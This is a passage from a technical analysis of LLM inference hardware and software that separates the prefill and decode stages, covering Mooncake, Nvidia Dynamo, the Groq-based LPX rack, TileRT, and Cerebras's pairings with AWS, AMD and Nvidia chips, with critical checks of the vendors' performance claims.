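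Both papers describe research prototypes. *Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system already in commercial use as the main platform for Kimi, the chatbot of the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Besides separating the stages, Mooncake pools the ordinary memory and solid-state drives of all the GPU servers into a shared store for KV caches. When a request arrives, the prefill machine loads any keys and values the store already holds for the prompt and processes the rest of it. As soon as it finishes a layer, it starts sending that layer's keys and values to the decode machine, so most of the transfer happens while prefill is still running. The transfers use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine write into another's memory without going through its operating system.

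Qin and colleagues replayed 23,000 real requests with a dummy model that had the same architecture as Llama 2 70B. They allowed at most 30 seconds for the first token and 0.1 seconds for each later one. Mooncake, with ten prefill and ten decode servers, met the limit for later tokens on nearly all requests, while twenty vLLM servers met it on 57%. They estimated that Mooncake could accept about 75% more requests within both limits. With artificial prompts of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, the gain ranged from 50% to 525%. But in that test vLLM had to process requests one at a time to keep the long prompts from delaying decode, so the 525% figure partly reflects a weak baseline.

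The tests also showed that dividing the servers poorly between the two stages can cancel the benefit. On two public datasets, Mooncake with three prefill servers and one decode server handled 20% and 40% more requests than four vLLM servers. With two servers for each stage, it took longer than vLLM to produce the first token.

Mooncake's operators wanted to reject requests before prefill if the decode machines were full, to avoid wasting work during overload. But the decode load when a request arrived did not reliably predict the load when its prefill ended. The system accepted many requests while the decode machines were lightly loaded, soon overloaded them, then rejected requests until the load fell again. This left each pool partly idle in turn. Predicting the decode load a short time ahead reduced these swings and, in a replay at double speed, cut rejected requests from 4,183 to 3,589.

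### When splitting helps

Later studies examined more systematically when splitting the two stages helps. For *Beyond the Buzz* (2025), Mitra, Borkar and colleagues at Nvidia simulated hundreds of thousands of configurations, mostly with Blackwell GPUs. Splitting helped most when prompts were much longer than answers and the model had more than about 10 billion parameters. A large model runs on many GPUs, which gives more options for arranging each pool differently. For workloads with long answers, chunked prefill on shared machines was often a good alternative.

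The best ratio between the pools also changed with the speed promised to users. For DeepSeek-R1, a large open model, 3.5 prefill GPUs per decode GPU worked well when slow output was acceptable but lost performance as the required speed rose. A ratio of 0.5 performed poorly at low speeds but better at high ones. Faster output requires smaller decode batches, so serving the same number of users takes more decode hardware. An operator can adjust the ratio by moving machines between pools if all the GPUs are identical, but not if each pool uses a different chip.

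Zhong and colleagues had already named two situations in which their design may not be worthwhile. Overnight jobs have no tight latency limits, so chunked prefill can fill every pass. An operator with only a few GPUs has too little hardware to divide between the two stages.

Agent workloads should be well suited to separating the two stages, since their prompts are long and their outputs short. Forys, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Disaggregation Pay?*, simulated systems with equal power budgets and found that doing so raised throughput by up to 82% on agent workloads, compared with 29% on chats. With chips designed for each stage, the gain on agent workloads reached 106%. Separating the stages beat running them together only when prefill made up a large part of the work.

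How much prefill an agent needs per token of decode depends on whether the cache survives between calls. Forys and colleagues describe agents as reprocessing a growing context on nearly every turn. In the TraceLab coding sessions, however, the median call has only about four tokens of prefill per token of decode if the cache survives from the previous call, and more than 500 if it doesn't. Better prefix reuse therefore weakens one of the reasons for splitting the stages.

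The case for using different chips for prefill and decode is that some chips are better suited to one stage than the other. *PDD* (2026) compared accelerators from several unnamed vendors with the H100. One reached 56.7% of the H100's speed in prefill and 38.7% in decode. Another, tested on a different model, reached 41.7% in prefill and 56.4% in decode. A third reached about 81% in prefill and was much faster than the H100 in decode, so using it for both stages would waste its main advantage.

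*Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (Usami, Vishwanath and Bethel, 2026) reports the closest published measurements to a pairing of GPUs with SRAM chips. It compares Llama 2 7B running on one A100 and on a rack of 72 Groq cards. The A100 took about 0.1 seconds to process a 1,600-token prompt, and the Groq rack took 4.1 seconds. In decode with a single user, each token took up to 13.6 ms on the A100 and about 3 ms on the rack.

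These figures imply that a request with 1,600 input tokens and 1,600 output tokens takes about 22 seconds on the A100 alone and 9 on the rack alone. With prefill on the A100 and decode on the rack, it would take about 5 seconds plus the time to transfer 0.8 GB of cache. Usami and colleagues modelled this combination but did not run it.

The comparison exaggerates the Groq rack's weakness in prefill, because the available software fed it the prompt one token at a time. It also compares 72 cards with a single GPU. Even so, the A100 produced more total tokens when serving more than four users at once, while the rack could serve only one because its 15.4 GB of SRAM could not hold a second user's full-length cache alongside the weights. The measurements are therefore convincing evidence that the combination is faster for one user, but they provide little evidence about its cost per token.

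Using different hardware for the two stages also creates problems that identical GPUs avoid. According to *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026), a concurrent proposal for combining GPUs from different vendors existed only in simulation and did not settle how to reconcile the vendors' different KV cache formats. *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026) argues that separate pools still leave resources unused. GPUs assigned to decode have idle arithmetic units, HBM-equipped prefill machines have idle memory bandwidth, and each pool needs its own memory. A decode chip with lower computing speed reduces the idle arithmetic capacity but not the idle memory bandwidth in the prefill machines.

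### Dynamo

Running separate pools requires software that routes each request and moves its cache with it. Nvidia released Dynamo, an open-source program that does this, in March 2025, and the Cerebras–Nvidia design relies on it for coordination. An inference engine on each machine runs the model, and Dynamo manages these engines.

Its router chooses the machines for each request. It keeps an index of the prompt prefixes cached on every machine and weighs the prefill each machine's cache would save against the work already waiting there. The June 2026 release divided this index into parts to serve larger installations, according to Nvidia's *Dynamo v1.2.0* (2026). Operators can also choose simpler rules that ignore the cache, such as sending each request to the least busy machine.

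Mooncake's published scheduling rule shows how such a decision works. For every prefill machine, it estimates

time to first token = queue + cache transfer + prefill of the uncached tokens

and picks the machine with the lowest total. Take an agent's call with 119,000 tokens of history and 875 new ones. As an illustration, assume that machines process 20,000 prompt tokens per second, that the history's cache takes up 12 GB and that the network carries 50 GB per second. Machine 1 holds the cache but has 4 seconds of work waiting. Machine 2 has only 1 second of work waiting but no cache.

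| Option | Queue | Transfer | Prefill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1, with its own cache | 4.0 s | – | 0.04 s | 4.0 s |
| Machine 2, processing the full prompt | 1.0 s | – | 6.0 s | 7.0 s |
| Machine 2, after copying the cache | 1.0 s | 0.24 s | 0.04 s | 1.3 s |

A router that considered only the queues would have machine 2 process the full prompt, which is the slowest option. If copying the cache were impossible, machine 1 would remain the better choice until its queue reached almost 7 seconds. With a fast network, copying is best, and it leaves the cache on both machines for later calls. When Qin and colleagues replayed real requests on eight prefill and eight decode machines, this rule gave a shorter average time to first token than random assignment or load balancing.

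Dynamo expresses the trade-off as adjustable scores, in which cached tokens do not all count equally. When an operator enables a cache shared between machines through Dynamo's policy file, a prefix found there gets half credit by default, according to Nvidia's *Deprecations*, a list of changes in each release. By default, Dynamo now also strips the billing header that the coding agent Claude Code puts at the start of its requests, according to the same list. If that header varies, it can prevent reuse of everything after it.

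GPU memory is too small to keep every idle session's cache, so Dynamo can move caches to cheaper tiers: the server's ordinary memory, then its solid-state drives, then network storage. Each tier has more room than the last but is slower to access. A drive that reads 10 GB per second would return the example's 12 GB cache in 1.2 seconds, compared with 6 seconds for prefill. These tiers could prevent many of the cache misses in the TraceLab sessions that followed user pauses of more than a few minutes.

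The Nvidia Inference Xfer Library (NIXL) moves the caches from prefill to decode machines and between the memory tiers. It gives the engines one set of commands for all these transfers, so they don't need separate code for each type of memory or network.

The last main component, the planner, adjusts the number of machines in each pool as traffic changes. In an example from Nvidia's introductory documentation for Dynamo, an operator names a model and asks for the first token within 200 ms and later tokens 20 ms apart (50 tokens per second), and Dynamo works out a deployment. To avoid overshooting, the planner now adds at most eight copies of a component at a time when it scales for throughput.

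Dynamo can also run both stages on the same machines. Two of the three ready-made configurations listed in the introduction do this, those for Llama 3 70B and Qwen3-32B. The third, for the much larger DeepSeek-R1, separates the stages.

Nvidia released version 1.6.0 on 22 October 2026 and lists version 1.7.0 as upcoming. Version 1.6.0 works with the inference engines vLLM 0.31.0, SGLang 0.5.21 and a release candidate of Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM 1.3.0.

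## Nvidia adds a second kind of chip for decode, September 2025 to autumn 2026

Dynamo could coordinate separate pools of GPUs for prefill and decode, but Nvidia still sold the same kind of GPU for both. In September 2025 it announced Rubin CPX, a processor meant for prefill. By March 2026 it had turned to decode, with a rack built on technology from Groq, one of the startups that had competed with Cerebras on speed.

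### Rubin CPX

Nvidia (2025) gave Rubin CPX 30 petaFLOPS of computing speed on 4-bit numbers and 128 GB of GDDR7, a type of memory common in graphics cards, in place of HBM. GDDR7 has much lower bandwidth, but it uses less power and costs far less per gigabyte, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's new CPX GPU aims to change the game in AI inference*. Prefill can make do with slower memory because it uses each weight for many tokens. At roughly 4 operations per byte for each prompt token, processing 8,000 tokens together takes 32,000 operations per byte. The chip could then run at full speed with a bandwidth of only

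30 × 10¹⁵ / 32,000 ≈ 0.94 TB per second,

less than an eighth of what a Blackwell Ultra GPU has.

Analysts disagreed about the chip's value. Patel, Nishball and Chen (2025), in SemiAnalysis's *Another Giant Leap*, called it a game changer and argued that separating the stages reaches its full potential only with specialized hardware for each. StorageReview, in *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Everything We Know*, saw little in it that the standard Rubin GPU lacked, except perhaps faster attention. The reference page *Rubin CPX* lists the chip's computing speed as only 20% above the standard Rubin's, so its main advantage was probably the cheaper memory.

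Nvidia expected to release Rubin CPX at the end of 2026. But at its GTC conference in March 2026, it presented the Groq-based decode rack, and StorageReview concluded that this had replaced the planned CPX rack. In the designs Nvidia published from then on, standard Rubin GPUs do the prefill.

### The Groq transaction

On 24 December 2025 Groq announced that it had given Nvidia a non-exclusive license to its inference technology. Groq's founder Jonathan Ross, its president Sunny Madra and other employees would join Nvidia. Groq would remain an independent company under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards, and keep running its cloud service.

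Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* describes the deal as a license agreement and the hiring of certain employees, and states that Nvidia bought no equity, existing products or customer contracts. By contrast, CNBC reported the deal as an acquisition, according to The American Bazaar, and Cerebras also calls it one on its blog. In August 2026 Groq was still a separate company and announced it would be among the first to offer Nvidia's new rack to customers.

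The accounts nevertheless resemble those for the purchase of a business. Nvidia valued the licensed technology at $2.5 billion, based on what it would cost to recreate. It recorded another $14.4 billion, about 85% of the total, as goodwill, which is the part of a purchase price that exceeds the value of the identifiable assets. The goodwill was mostly for the workforce and the technology's future development.

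Nvidia's filing gives the price as $13 billion at closing and $4 billion within a year. The often-quoted figure of $20 billion appears in *Letter from Senators Warren, Blumenthal to NVIDIA on Groq Deal*. The two US senators call the deal a takeover and write that it "appears to be structured to evade scrutiny by antitrust regulators".

### The Groq 3 LPX rack

The Groq 3 LPX rack contains 256 of Groq's chips, which Nvidia calls language processing units (LPUs). Each has 500 MB of SRAM. The table compares the rack with a pair of CS-3 systems and with Vera Rubin NVL72, the GPU rack that follows GB300 NVL72. The LPX figures come from an Nvidia post from March 2026, and the Vera Rubin figures come from Nvidia's May post.

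| | Groq 3 LPX | Rack of two CS-3 systems | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 256 LPUs | 2 wafers | 72 GPUs |
| Memory | 128 GB of SRAM | 88 GB of SRAM | 20.7 TB of HBM |
| Memory bandwidth | 40,000 TB/s | 42,000 TB/s | 1,600 TB/s |
| Computing speed | 315 petaFLOPS (8-bit) | about 31 petaFLOPS (16-bit) | 3,600 petaFLOPS (4-bit) |

LPX and the Cerebras rack have nearly the same memory bandwidth, but LPX has a higher computing speed. Its machine balance is 315 / 40, or about 8 operations per byte. Decode with 8-bit weights needs 2 operations per byte for each user, so memory bandwidth limits decode speed until about four users share a pass.

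The two machines differ most in the speed of their connections. Each LPU can exchange 2.5 TB per second with other LPUs, counting both directions, while an entire CS-3 has 0.15 TB per second of external bandwidth. LPUs can therefore split a single layer and work on it simultaneously, whereas Cerebras' wafers have to work one after another.

When a layer is divided among hundreds of chips and the rack serves only one or a few users, the chips exchange tiny pieces of data. On an ordinary network, choosing a link, synchronizing the two ends and settling conflicts can take longer than sending the data. Groq's compiler, the software that prepares a model for the chips, avoids this delay by planning every calculation and transfer in advance, down to the clock cycle. A chip sends data as soon as the data is ready, and the receiving chip uses it in the cycle it arrives. The chips work in units of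 320 bytes, so they can send the first part of a result while still computing the rest.

Artificial Analysis tested an LPX system in one of Nvidia's data centers on Gemma 4 31B, an open model with 31 billion parameters. Nvidia reports a median of 3,431 tokens per second with a context of 100,000 tokens and 3,382 with 10,000, so the longer context caused no slowdown. But Gemma's weights take up only 31 GB at 8 bits each. A model the size of Kimi K3, with 1.5 TB of weights at 4 bits each, would fill about 12 LPX racks before storing any user's cache.

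### Splitting attention from the feed-forward layers

Nvidia is addressing the shortage of SRAM mainly by dividing the work within decode. Besides attention, each layer of a language model has a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately using only fixed weights. In many large models, this network consists of numerous "experts", and each token uses a few of them.

*Nvidia Inference* (2026) explains that these two parts need different hardware. Attention needs room for the caches, so it suits GPUs with HBM. The feed-forward network needs no cache, so it can run from SRAM without filling that memory as conversations grow. A larger batch also spreads its weight reads over more users. Nvidia calls this split attention–FFN disaggregation. The GPUs compute attention for the current token and send the intermediate result to the LPUs, which run the feed-forward network and send their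 result back. This exchange repeats through the model's layers until the next token is finished.

While the LPUs process one group of requests, the GPUs can work on another, which keeps both busy. This doesn't shorten an individual user's wait, because each token still has to make every trip between the two kinds of chip. The split still requires many LPX racks, because the feed-forward networks hold most of the weights in mixture-of-experts models.

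### Drafting on one machine and checking on another

LPX can also speed up a model that stays entirely on the GPUs, through speculative decoding. Nvidia proposes running the small draft model on LPX, where it easily fits, and the large model that checks the drafts on Vera Rubin. The GPUs accept the correct tokens and send back the position where the draft went wrong, and LPX continues from there.

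The gain depends on how many drafted tokens the large model accepts. If the large model makes 100 passes per second and each yields four tokens on average, the user receives 400 tokens per second. A faster draft model shortens the time between passes but can't speed up the passes themselves.

### What crosses the network

Nvidia's August post lists both arrangements alongside the simpler one, in which the GPUs run prefill and LPX runs all of decode. The three place very different demands on the network. The table shows these demands for the median agent call in the TraceLab sessions, which has 119,000 tokens of history, 875 new tokens and 214 tokens of output.

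The illustrative sizes assume a 12 GB cache for the history and 7,000 bytes of intermediate results. In Nvidia's design, the racks exchange data once per full-attention layer, and the model has 24 of these layers, as Kimi K3 does. For drafting, four tokens pass each check.

| Split | Work on LPX | What crosses | Exchanges per call | Data per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill from decode | All of decode | KV cache | 1 | 12 GB, or 88 MB if LPX still holds the history |
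| Attention from feed-forward | Feed-forward networks | Intermediate results, both ways | about 5,100 | 72 MB |
| Draft from large model | Small draft model | Draft tokens and corrections | about 54 | about 1 KB |

Splitting attention from the feed-forward networks can move less data than sending the cache, but every exchange delays the next token. If a one-way trip takes 5 microseconds, 24 round trips add 240 microseconds per token, which limits one user to about 4,200 tokens per second before counting any calculation time. A model with 60 full-attention layers would be limited to about 1,700. Sending the cache causes one delay before decode starts and none afterwards, but the cache must then fit in SRAM. Ten sessions with 12 GB each would nearly fill an LPX rack, even without any weights.

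### Nvidia's claims for the combined system

Nvidia claims that Vera Rubin and LPX together deliver up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt of its older GB200 NVL72 rack. The figure applies at 400 tokens per second per user, for a 2-trillion-parameter model with a context of 400,000 tokens.

At that speed, GPUs are close to their limit and produce few tokens in total, so a large ratio is easy to reach. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?*, a SemiAnalysis article by Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026), describes one configuration in which raising the speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second per user reduced each GPU's total throughput from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. A comparison at a lower speed would give a much smaller ratio.

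The comparison with GB200 also includes the improvement in the GPUs themselves. Nvidia estimates revenue per megawatt at up to 5 times GB200's with Vera Rubin alone and up to 10 times with LPX added, so by that measure LPX contributes a factor of two.

Nvidia announced on 24 August 2026 that LPX was in full production and that Nebius was the first AI cloud to adopt it. That month, the performance of LPX combined with Vera Rubin was still a projection, for a hypothetical version of the open model GPT-OSS 120B enlarged to 2 trillion parameters. Peddie's *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference* also described the pairing as something Nvidia planned. The Gemma result therefore shows how fast LPX is on a small model, but is not evidence for the 35-fold claim.

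### TileRT: faster decode on ordinary GPUs

Part of the speed gap between GPUs and SRAM machines comes from software. Eight B200 GPUs can read 64 TB per second from memory. GLM-5, an open model with 744 billion parameters, requires reading about 42 GB of weights per token at 8 bits, so bandwidth alone would allow about 1,500 tokens per second for one user. Ordinary inference engines are much slower because they run the model as thousands of small GPU programs, called kernels, each of which has to start, synchronize and write its unfinished results to HBM. These delays hardly matter with a large batch, but they take up most of the time with a single user.

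TileRT, from the community behind the GPU programming language TileLang, compiles all of decode into one kernel that runs until the answer is complete. It overlaps loading, calculation and communication, and keeps intermediate results on the chip where possible. It can also give GPUs different jobs. In the attention layers of GLM-5.1, one GPU selects the earlier tokens to consider while the other seven do the rest.

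Shan and colleagues compared TileRT on eight B200 GPUs with the fastest results from conventional engines, some of which ran on newer hardware. The table gives tokens per second for one user.

| Engine and precision | 1,000 input and 1,000 output tokens | 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| TileRT, 8-bit | 494 | 340 |
| Best conventional engine, 8-bit | 136 | 114 |
| Best conventional engine, 4-bit | 256 | 181 |

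TileRT was nearly twice as fast as the best 4-bit result even though it read twice as many bytes per weight. However, each group of eight GPUs could serve only one request at a time. With the longer prompts, TileRT processed 160 tokens per second per GPU, counting input and output. A GB300 system serving 12 requests at once processed about 240 per GPU and gave each user 154 tokens per second.

TileRT also needs substantial engineering work for every new model architecture. In August 2026 its public version supported only GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Shan and colleagues had not yet tested it on agent sessions, where its speed would also depend on sending only the new part of the cache between calls.

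Xiaomi and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, already use TileRT for the fast versions of their models. Conventional engines on other GPUs do the prefill, and the same prefill pool can supply an ordinary decode pool for users who don't pay for speed. Shan and colleagues argue that many providers will prefer running a fast tier on GPUs they already own to buying separate machines. They concede that software can only approach the limit set by HBM bandwidth, and that SRAM machines have a much higher limit.

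### A partner with a competing machine

By autumn 2026 Nvidia had its own SRAM machine for decode in full production, and customers could also get faster single-user output from its GPUs through TileRT. Nvidia advertised LPX as four times as fast as the nearest alternative on Gemma 4. In its May post, Nvidia had criticized designs with "large concentrations of on-die compute and memory", arguing that their performance deteriorates once a model needs several chips. Nvidia named no company, but the description fits Cerebras' wafers.

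The December collaboration assigns all of decode to the CS-3, although LPX can also do that job. It pairs the CS-3 with GB300 racks, whereas Nvidia had presented LPX as a companion to the newer Vera Rubin.

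## Cerebras pairs its wafers with other companies' chips, March to November 2026

Nvidia had strong hardware for prefill and added a chip for decode. Cerebras's wafers were fast at decode, but processing prompts took time they could have spent generating output. Before its agreement with Nvidia, Cerebras arranged to move prefill to Amazon's chips in March 2026 and to AMD's in July. In November, it published a result from a service that customers were already using.

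### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, and Cerebras announced their collaboration on 13 March 2026. *AWS Rises to the Agentic AI Moment With Cerebras Integration* (Burke, 2026) describes it as a multi-year arrangement. AWS would install Cerebras's CS-3 systems in its data centers. Servers with Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, would run prefill, and the CS-3 would run decode. Customers would use the combination through Bedrock, the AWS service that gives access to many companies' models.

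The Elastic Fabric Adapter, a network device that AWS developed, carries the KV cache from Trainium to the wafer. Like RDMA, it bypasses the server's operating system, and it automatically reduces network congestion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Cerebras (2026) promised five times as much high-speed token capacity "in the same hardware footprint", but named no model and did not explain the calculation. It also said that separating prefill from decode suits large, stable workloads. Most customers have a mix of workloads with different proportions of prefill and decode, and Cerebras still considered it better for them to run both stages on the wafers. AWS and Cerebras therefore planned to offer both arrangements and let customers choose for each workload.

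Amazon (2026) expected to launch the service within a couple of months. In late July, eWeek's *AMD and Cerebras Split AI Inference Between Helios and Wafer-Scale Chips* (2026) still described the service as something Cerebras was pursuing. In mid-November, Talpade listed AWS among the partners with early access to Cerebras' software for separating the stages. This suggests the combination of Trainium and CS-3 was not yet generally available.

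By then AWS was also preparing its own decode chip. On 1 December, the day Cerebras and Nvidia announced their collaboration, AWS presented Trainium3SR, which pairs Trainium3 for prefill with a new SRAM chip for decode. Dotson (2026), in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*, reports that Amazon's new model Ergo generates 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 with the SRAM chip. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active, according to Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*.

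The 2,200 tokens per second is more than twice the 981 that Artificial Analysis measured for Cerebras on Kimi K2.6, a model of similar size, but it is a peak speed that Amazon reported for its own model. Trainium3SR is in limited preview, with more capacity due over the following months, so AWS can't yet replace the CS-3 with it at scale. But AWS now has hardware for the job it had assigned to Cerebras.

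### AMD's Helios

On 23 July 2026 Cerebras announced a similar partnership with AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs. Helios, AMD's rack of 72 Instinct MI455X GPUs, would process the prompts, and Cerebras' wafers would generate the output. This time Cerebras planned to install the Helios racks in its own data centers. AMD (2026) expected the service to be available first through Cerebras' cloud, in the second half of 2026.

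AMD and Cerebras projected that Helios plus wafers would produce up to five times as many tokens per second per watt as wafers alone. According to a footnote in the announcement, they modelled both setups running the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6 at a similar speed for each user. SiliconANGLE's *Disaggregated AI inference with Cerebras and AMD* (2026) described the gain as an improvement over "existing solutions", which is much broader than the footnote supports. The calculation did not include Nvidia hardware or a Helios rack running both stages.

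At the time of the announcement, the companies had not named the network that would connect the machines. eWeek also noted that they had not released prices, a list of supported models, or results from a working system.

The supply of Helios racks was another uncertainty. SemiAnalysis wrote in July that production was increasing slowly, partly because the rack's trays still used internal cables, which Nvidia was removing from its Rubin racks. Cerebras' marketing chief, Julie Choi, said Helios would be in the company's data centers before the end of 2026.

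AMD GPUs were handling prefill for at least one Cerebras service by November, within the promised period. Talpade calls them "AMD Instinct GPUs", the name of AMD's whole family of AI chips, and does not mention Helios in connection with that service, so the GPUs may have been an older model.

### CS-4: the same wafer at twice the clock speed

Cerebras introduced the CS-4 on 18 August 2026. Its processor, the WSE-3 Turbo, has the same transistor count, cores, SRAM and manufacturing process as the WSE-3. It differs in clock speed, which rises from about 1.4 to 2.8 GHz, according to The Register, as cited in The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system*. Doubling the clock speed doubles everything the wafer does in a second, including reading its memory, but leaves its memory capacity unchanged.

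| | CS-3 | CS-4 |
|---|---|---|
| SRAM per wafer | 44 GB | 44 GB |
| Memory bandwidth per wafer | 21 PB/s | 43 PB/s |
| External bandwidth per wafer | 1.2 Tb/s (150 GB/s) | 2.4 Tb/s (300 GB/s) |
| Delay between wafers through a switch | 5 µs | 3 µs |
| Wafers per rack | 2 | 3 |
| Power per wafer | 23 or 27 kW | 42–45 kW |

The CS-4's power figure is a third of the 125 to 135 kW that Xie and colleagues give for a rack. Cerebras had not published a power figure for the CS-4 at launch, according to ServeTheHome.

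Running a wafer at this speed takes nearly twice as much power. Cerebras moved the power converters to about half a millimeter from the wafer, compared with about 50 millimeters in a typical GPU system, so that less energy turns into heat on the way. Each wafer now sits in a removable module, which Cerebras calls a backpack, with its own cooling and network connections. The power supplies go into the front of the rack first, and technicians attach the backpacks to the rear on site. Cerebras (2026) claims that this shortens installation from days to hours.

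The CS-4's new network connections matter most for working with other companies' chips. The system supports RDMA over ordinary Ethernet, so a GPU server can send a KV cache to it over standard equipment. Operators can replace the network module without redesigning the rest of the system. Xie and colleagues think Cerebras had AWS in mind, since AWS would want to fit its own network adapter. Cerebras named Helios and Trainium as possible pairings for the CS-4.

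External bandwidth and decode speed have both doubled. Filling the 28 GB of cache space in the Kimi K3 example would take about 0.1 seconds instead of 0.2, but the wafers could generate about as many tokens in 0.1 seconds as they previously could in 0.2.

#### What doubling the clock speed does not improve

The CS-4 does little for energy efficiency. Each wafer draws 42 to 45 kW, compared with 23 or 27 kW for a CS-3, depending on the Cerebras specification. Doubling performance at that power improves performance per watt by between 2% and 30%. Xie and colleagues expect a slight improvement at best. They expect a bigger reduction in cost per token, because a CS-4 wafer should cost about as much to build as a CS-3 and produce nearly twice the tokens.

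Cerebras nevertheless claims that its "CS-4 solution" delivers up to ten times the CS-3's throughput per watt. Most of that gain must come from something other than the wafer, probably from moving prefill to other chips. Even a fivefold gain from separate prefill, combined with the 2% to 30% improvement, gives only about 5 to 6.5 times the throughput per watt. The Next Web considers the tenfold claim plausible because the CS-4 rack draws about half the power of comparable GPU racks, but Cerebras compared it with the CS-3, not with GPUs. Cerebras cites "internal benchmarking and projections" as its source.

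The wafer also remains slow at prefill for the power it uses. Without the assumption that most numbers are zeros, its computing speed is about 25 petaFLOPS according to The Next Web, or 31 if one doubles SemiAnalysis' figure for the CS-3. A GB300 rack is still 11 to 14 times as fast per kilowatt, though this again compares the rack's speed at 4 bits with the wafer's at 16.

Large models still need as many wafers as before. Kimi K3's 59 wafers would fill 20 CS-4 racks and draw about 2.6 MW, compared with up to 1.6 MW for 59 CS-3 systems. The CS-4 systems could hold no more users' caches than the CS-3s, but each user could receive output up to twice as fast. Splitting attention from the feed-forward layers, as Nvidia does with LPX, and keeping the caches on GPUs would free up memory on the wafers. Xie and colleagues say Cerebras claims to support this too. But Talpade argues for separating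 only prefill from decode when the goal is speed for each user.

#### Cerebras' speed and bandwidth claims

Cerebras advertises the CS-4 as up to 30 times as fast as GPU systems. Gear Live's *Cerebras Built a Chip the Size of a Dinner Plate* (2026) traces the figure to one model, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-120B, on which Cerebras reported more than 4,400 tokens per second per user. The GPU systems are unnamed, but the ratio implies that they reached about 150 tokens per second per user.

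Cerebras promises over 1,000 tokens per second for models with more than 10 trillion parameters, extrapolating from its own tests. At 4 bits per parameter, such a model needs at least 114 wafers. If direct links between wafers take 2 microseconds each, link delays alone would limit one user to about 4,400 tokens per second, which is above the promised speed. Calculation and the space needed for caches would lower this limit.

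In Talpade's November post, Cerebras claims 5,400 times the memory bandwidth of a GB300 GPU. This matches the CS-4:

43.2 PB/s / 8 TB/s = 5,400.

The ratio is 2,625 for the CS-3, which ran the service described in the same post. The post also claims 350 times the SRAM capacity, but that figure excludes the GPU's HBM, which holds most of the model. With HBM included, the GPU has more than six times as much memory as the wafer.

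Cerebras said in August that it would ship the first CS-4 systems that quarter. It disclosed no customer agreements or prices for them, according to The Next Web. The November result came from CS-3 systems, and the collaboration with Nvidia also begins with the CS-3. *Cerebras and Nvidia split the inference job* (Peddie, 2026) places the CS-4 and its successor in the companies' plans for 2027.

### CS-5

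The CS-5, planned for 2027, will put a new wafer in the same kind of rack. Cerebras' *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026) gives a target of up to 10,000 tokens per second per user on Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS-120B. For much larger models such as Kimi and GPT-5.6 Sol, the targets are up to 5,000 tokens per second per user and 3 million tokens per second per megawatt. The post gives no memory capacity or power draw for the new wafer.

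These two targets together would require a lot of memory. If each user receives at most 5,000 tokens per second, producing 3 million output tokens per second from each megawatt means serving at least 600 requests at once. If Kimi K3 ran on 59 wafers with the CS-4's memory and power, the 2.6 MW installation would have to serve more than 1,500 requests at once, leaving each about 18 MB of cache on every full-attention wafer. At the 1,000 bytes per token assumed earlier, that holds about 18,000 tokens, while coding agents typically send around 100,000. To reach both targets with agents, the CS-5 would need much more memory per wafer, much lower power or a more compact cache.

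Cerebras expects a bigger increase in memory from the CS-6, which will have DRAM, a denser kind of memory than SRAM, stacked on the wafer. It has not announced a date for the CS-6.

### The production result of 14 November

On 17 November 2026 Cerebras announced that it was running prefill and decode on separate hardware in its own cloud. On 14 November it had moved prefill for a GPT-OSS-120B service shared by many customers from CS-3 systems to AMD GPUs, leaving decode on the CS-3s. Talpade reports that the service's throughput per megawatt rose to five times its earlier level, with no loss in generation speed.

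How much the change could gain depends on how busy prefill had kept the wafers. Suppose it took up a share f of their time, including any time that answers spent waiting for prompts to finish. Without prefill, the wafers have all their time for decode instead of a share of 1 − f, so they can serve 1/(1 − f) times as many requests. The GPUs also use power, which lowers the gain per megawatt:

gain = 1 / (1 − f) × wafer power / total power.

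This assumes that the wafers' power and the mix of requests stay the same. If the GPUs used no power, a fivefold gain would require f to be 0.8. Since they do use power, prefill must have taken up more than 80% of the wafers' time. The table shows how the required share rises with the GPUs' power, and what the gain would be on a service where prefill took up half the time.

| GPUs' share of total power | f required for a fivefold gain | Gain if f is 0.5 |
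|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 0.84 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 0.86 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 1.0 |

There is no gain if the GPUs' share of the power is as large as the share of time prefill used to take.

An f of 0.8 or more is plausible for a wafer. On a GPU, processing many prompt tokens together makes each one take far less time than an output token. A wafer gains much less from this because its cores are slower than its memory even in decode. If prompt and output tokens took equally long, f would be 0.8 with four prompt tokens for every output token. The median call in the TraceLab coding sessions has almost exactly this ratio when its cache is still available. Prompt tokens probably take somewhat less time in practice, so the service would have needed longer prompts or shorter answers to reach 0.8.

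Interference between the stages may also have contributed. In the DistServe tests, a GPU running both stages handled less than half as many requests within the latency limits as its speed at each stage alone would have allowed. If prompts similarly delayed answers on the wafers, moving the prompts off the wafers would have recovered that time too.

The result is therefore believable, but it depends heavily on the traffic that afternoon. Talpade's graph covers just over four hours, including the time before the change, and the post does not give the lengths of prompts and answers or the ratio of GPUs to wafers. It also does not specify whether the service handled five times as much traffic or the same traffic with fewer machines. A service with long answers, or one that reused more of its caches, would have gained less.

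GPT-OSS-120B is also a small model for this hardware. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up about 60 GB and would fit on two wafers, while Kimi K3 needs 59 wafers. Larger models with long histories have to send bigger caches between machines, and the test provides little evidence about how well that works. The November measurement found the same factor of five as the July projection but doesn't confirm it, because the projection was for Kimi K2.6, which has about eight times as many parameters.

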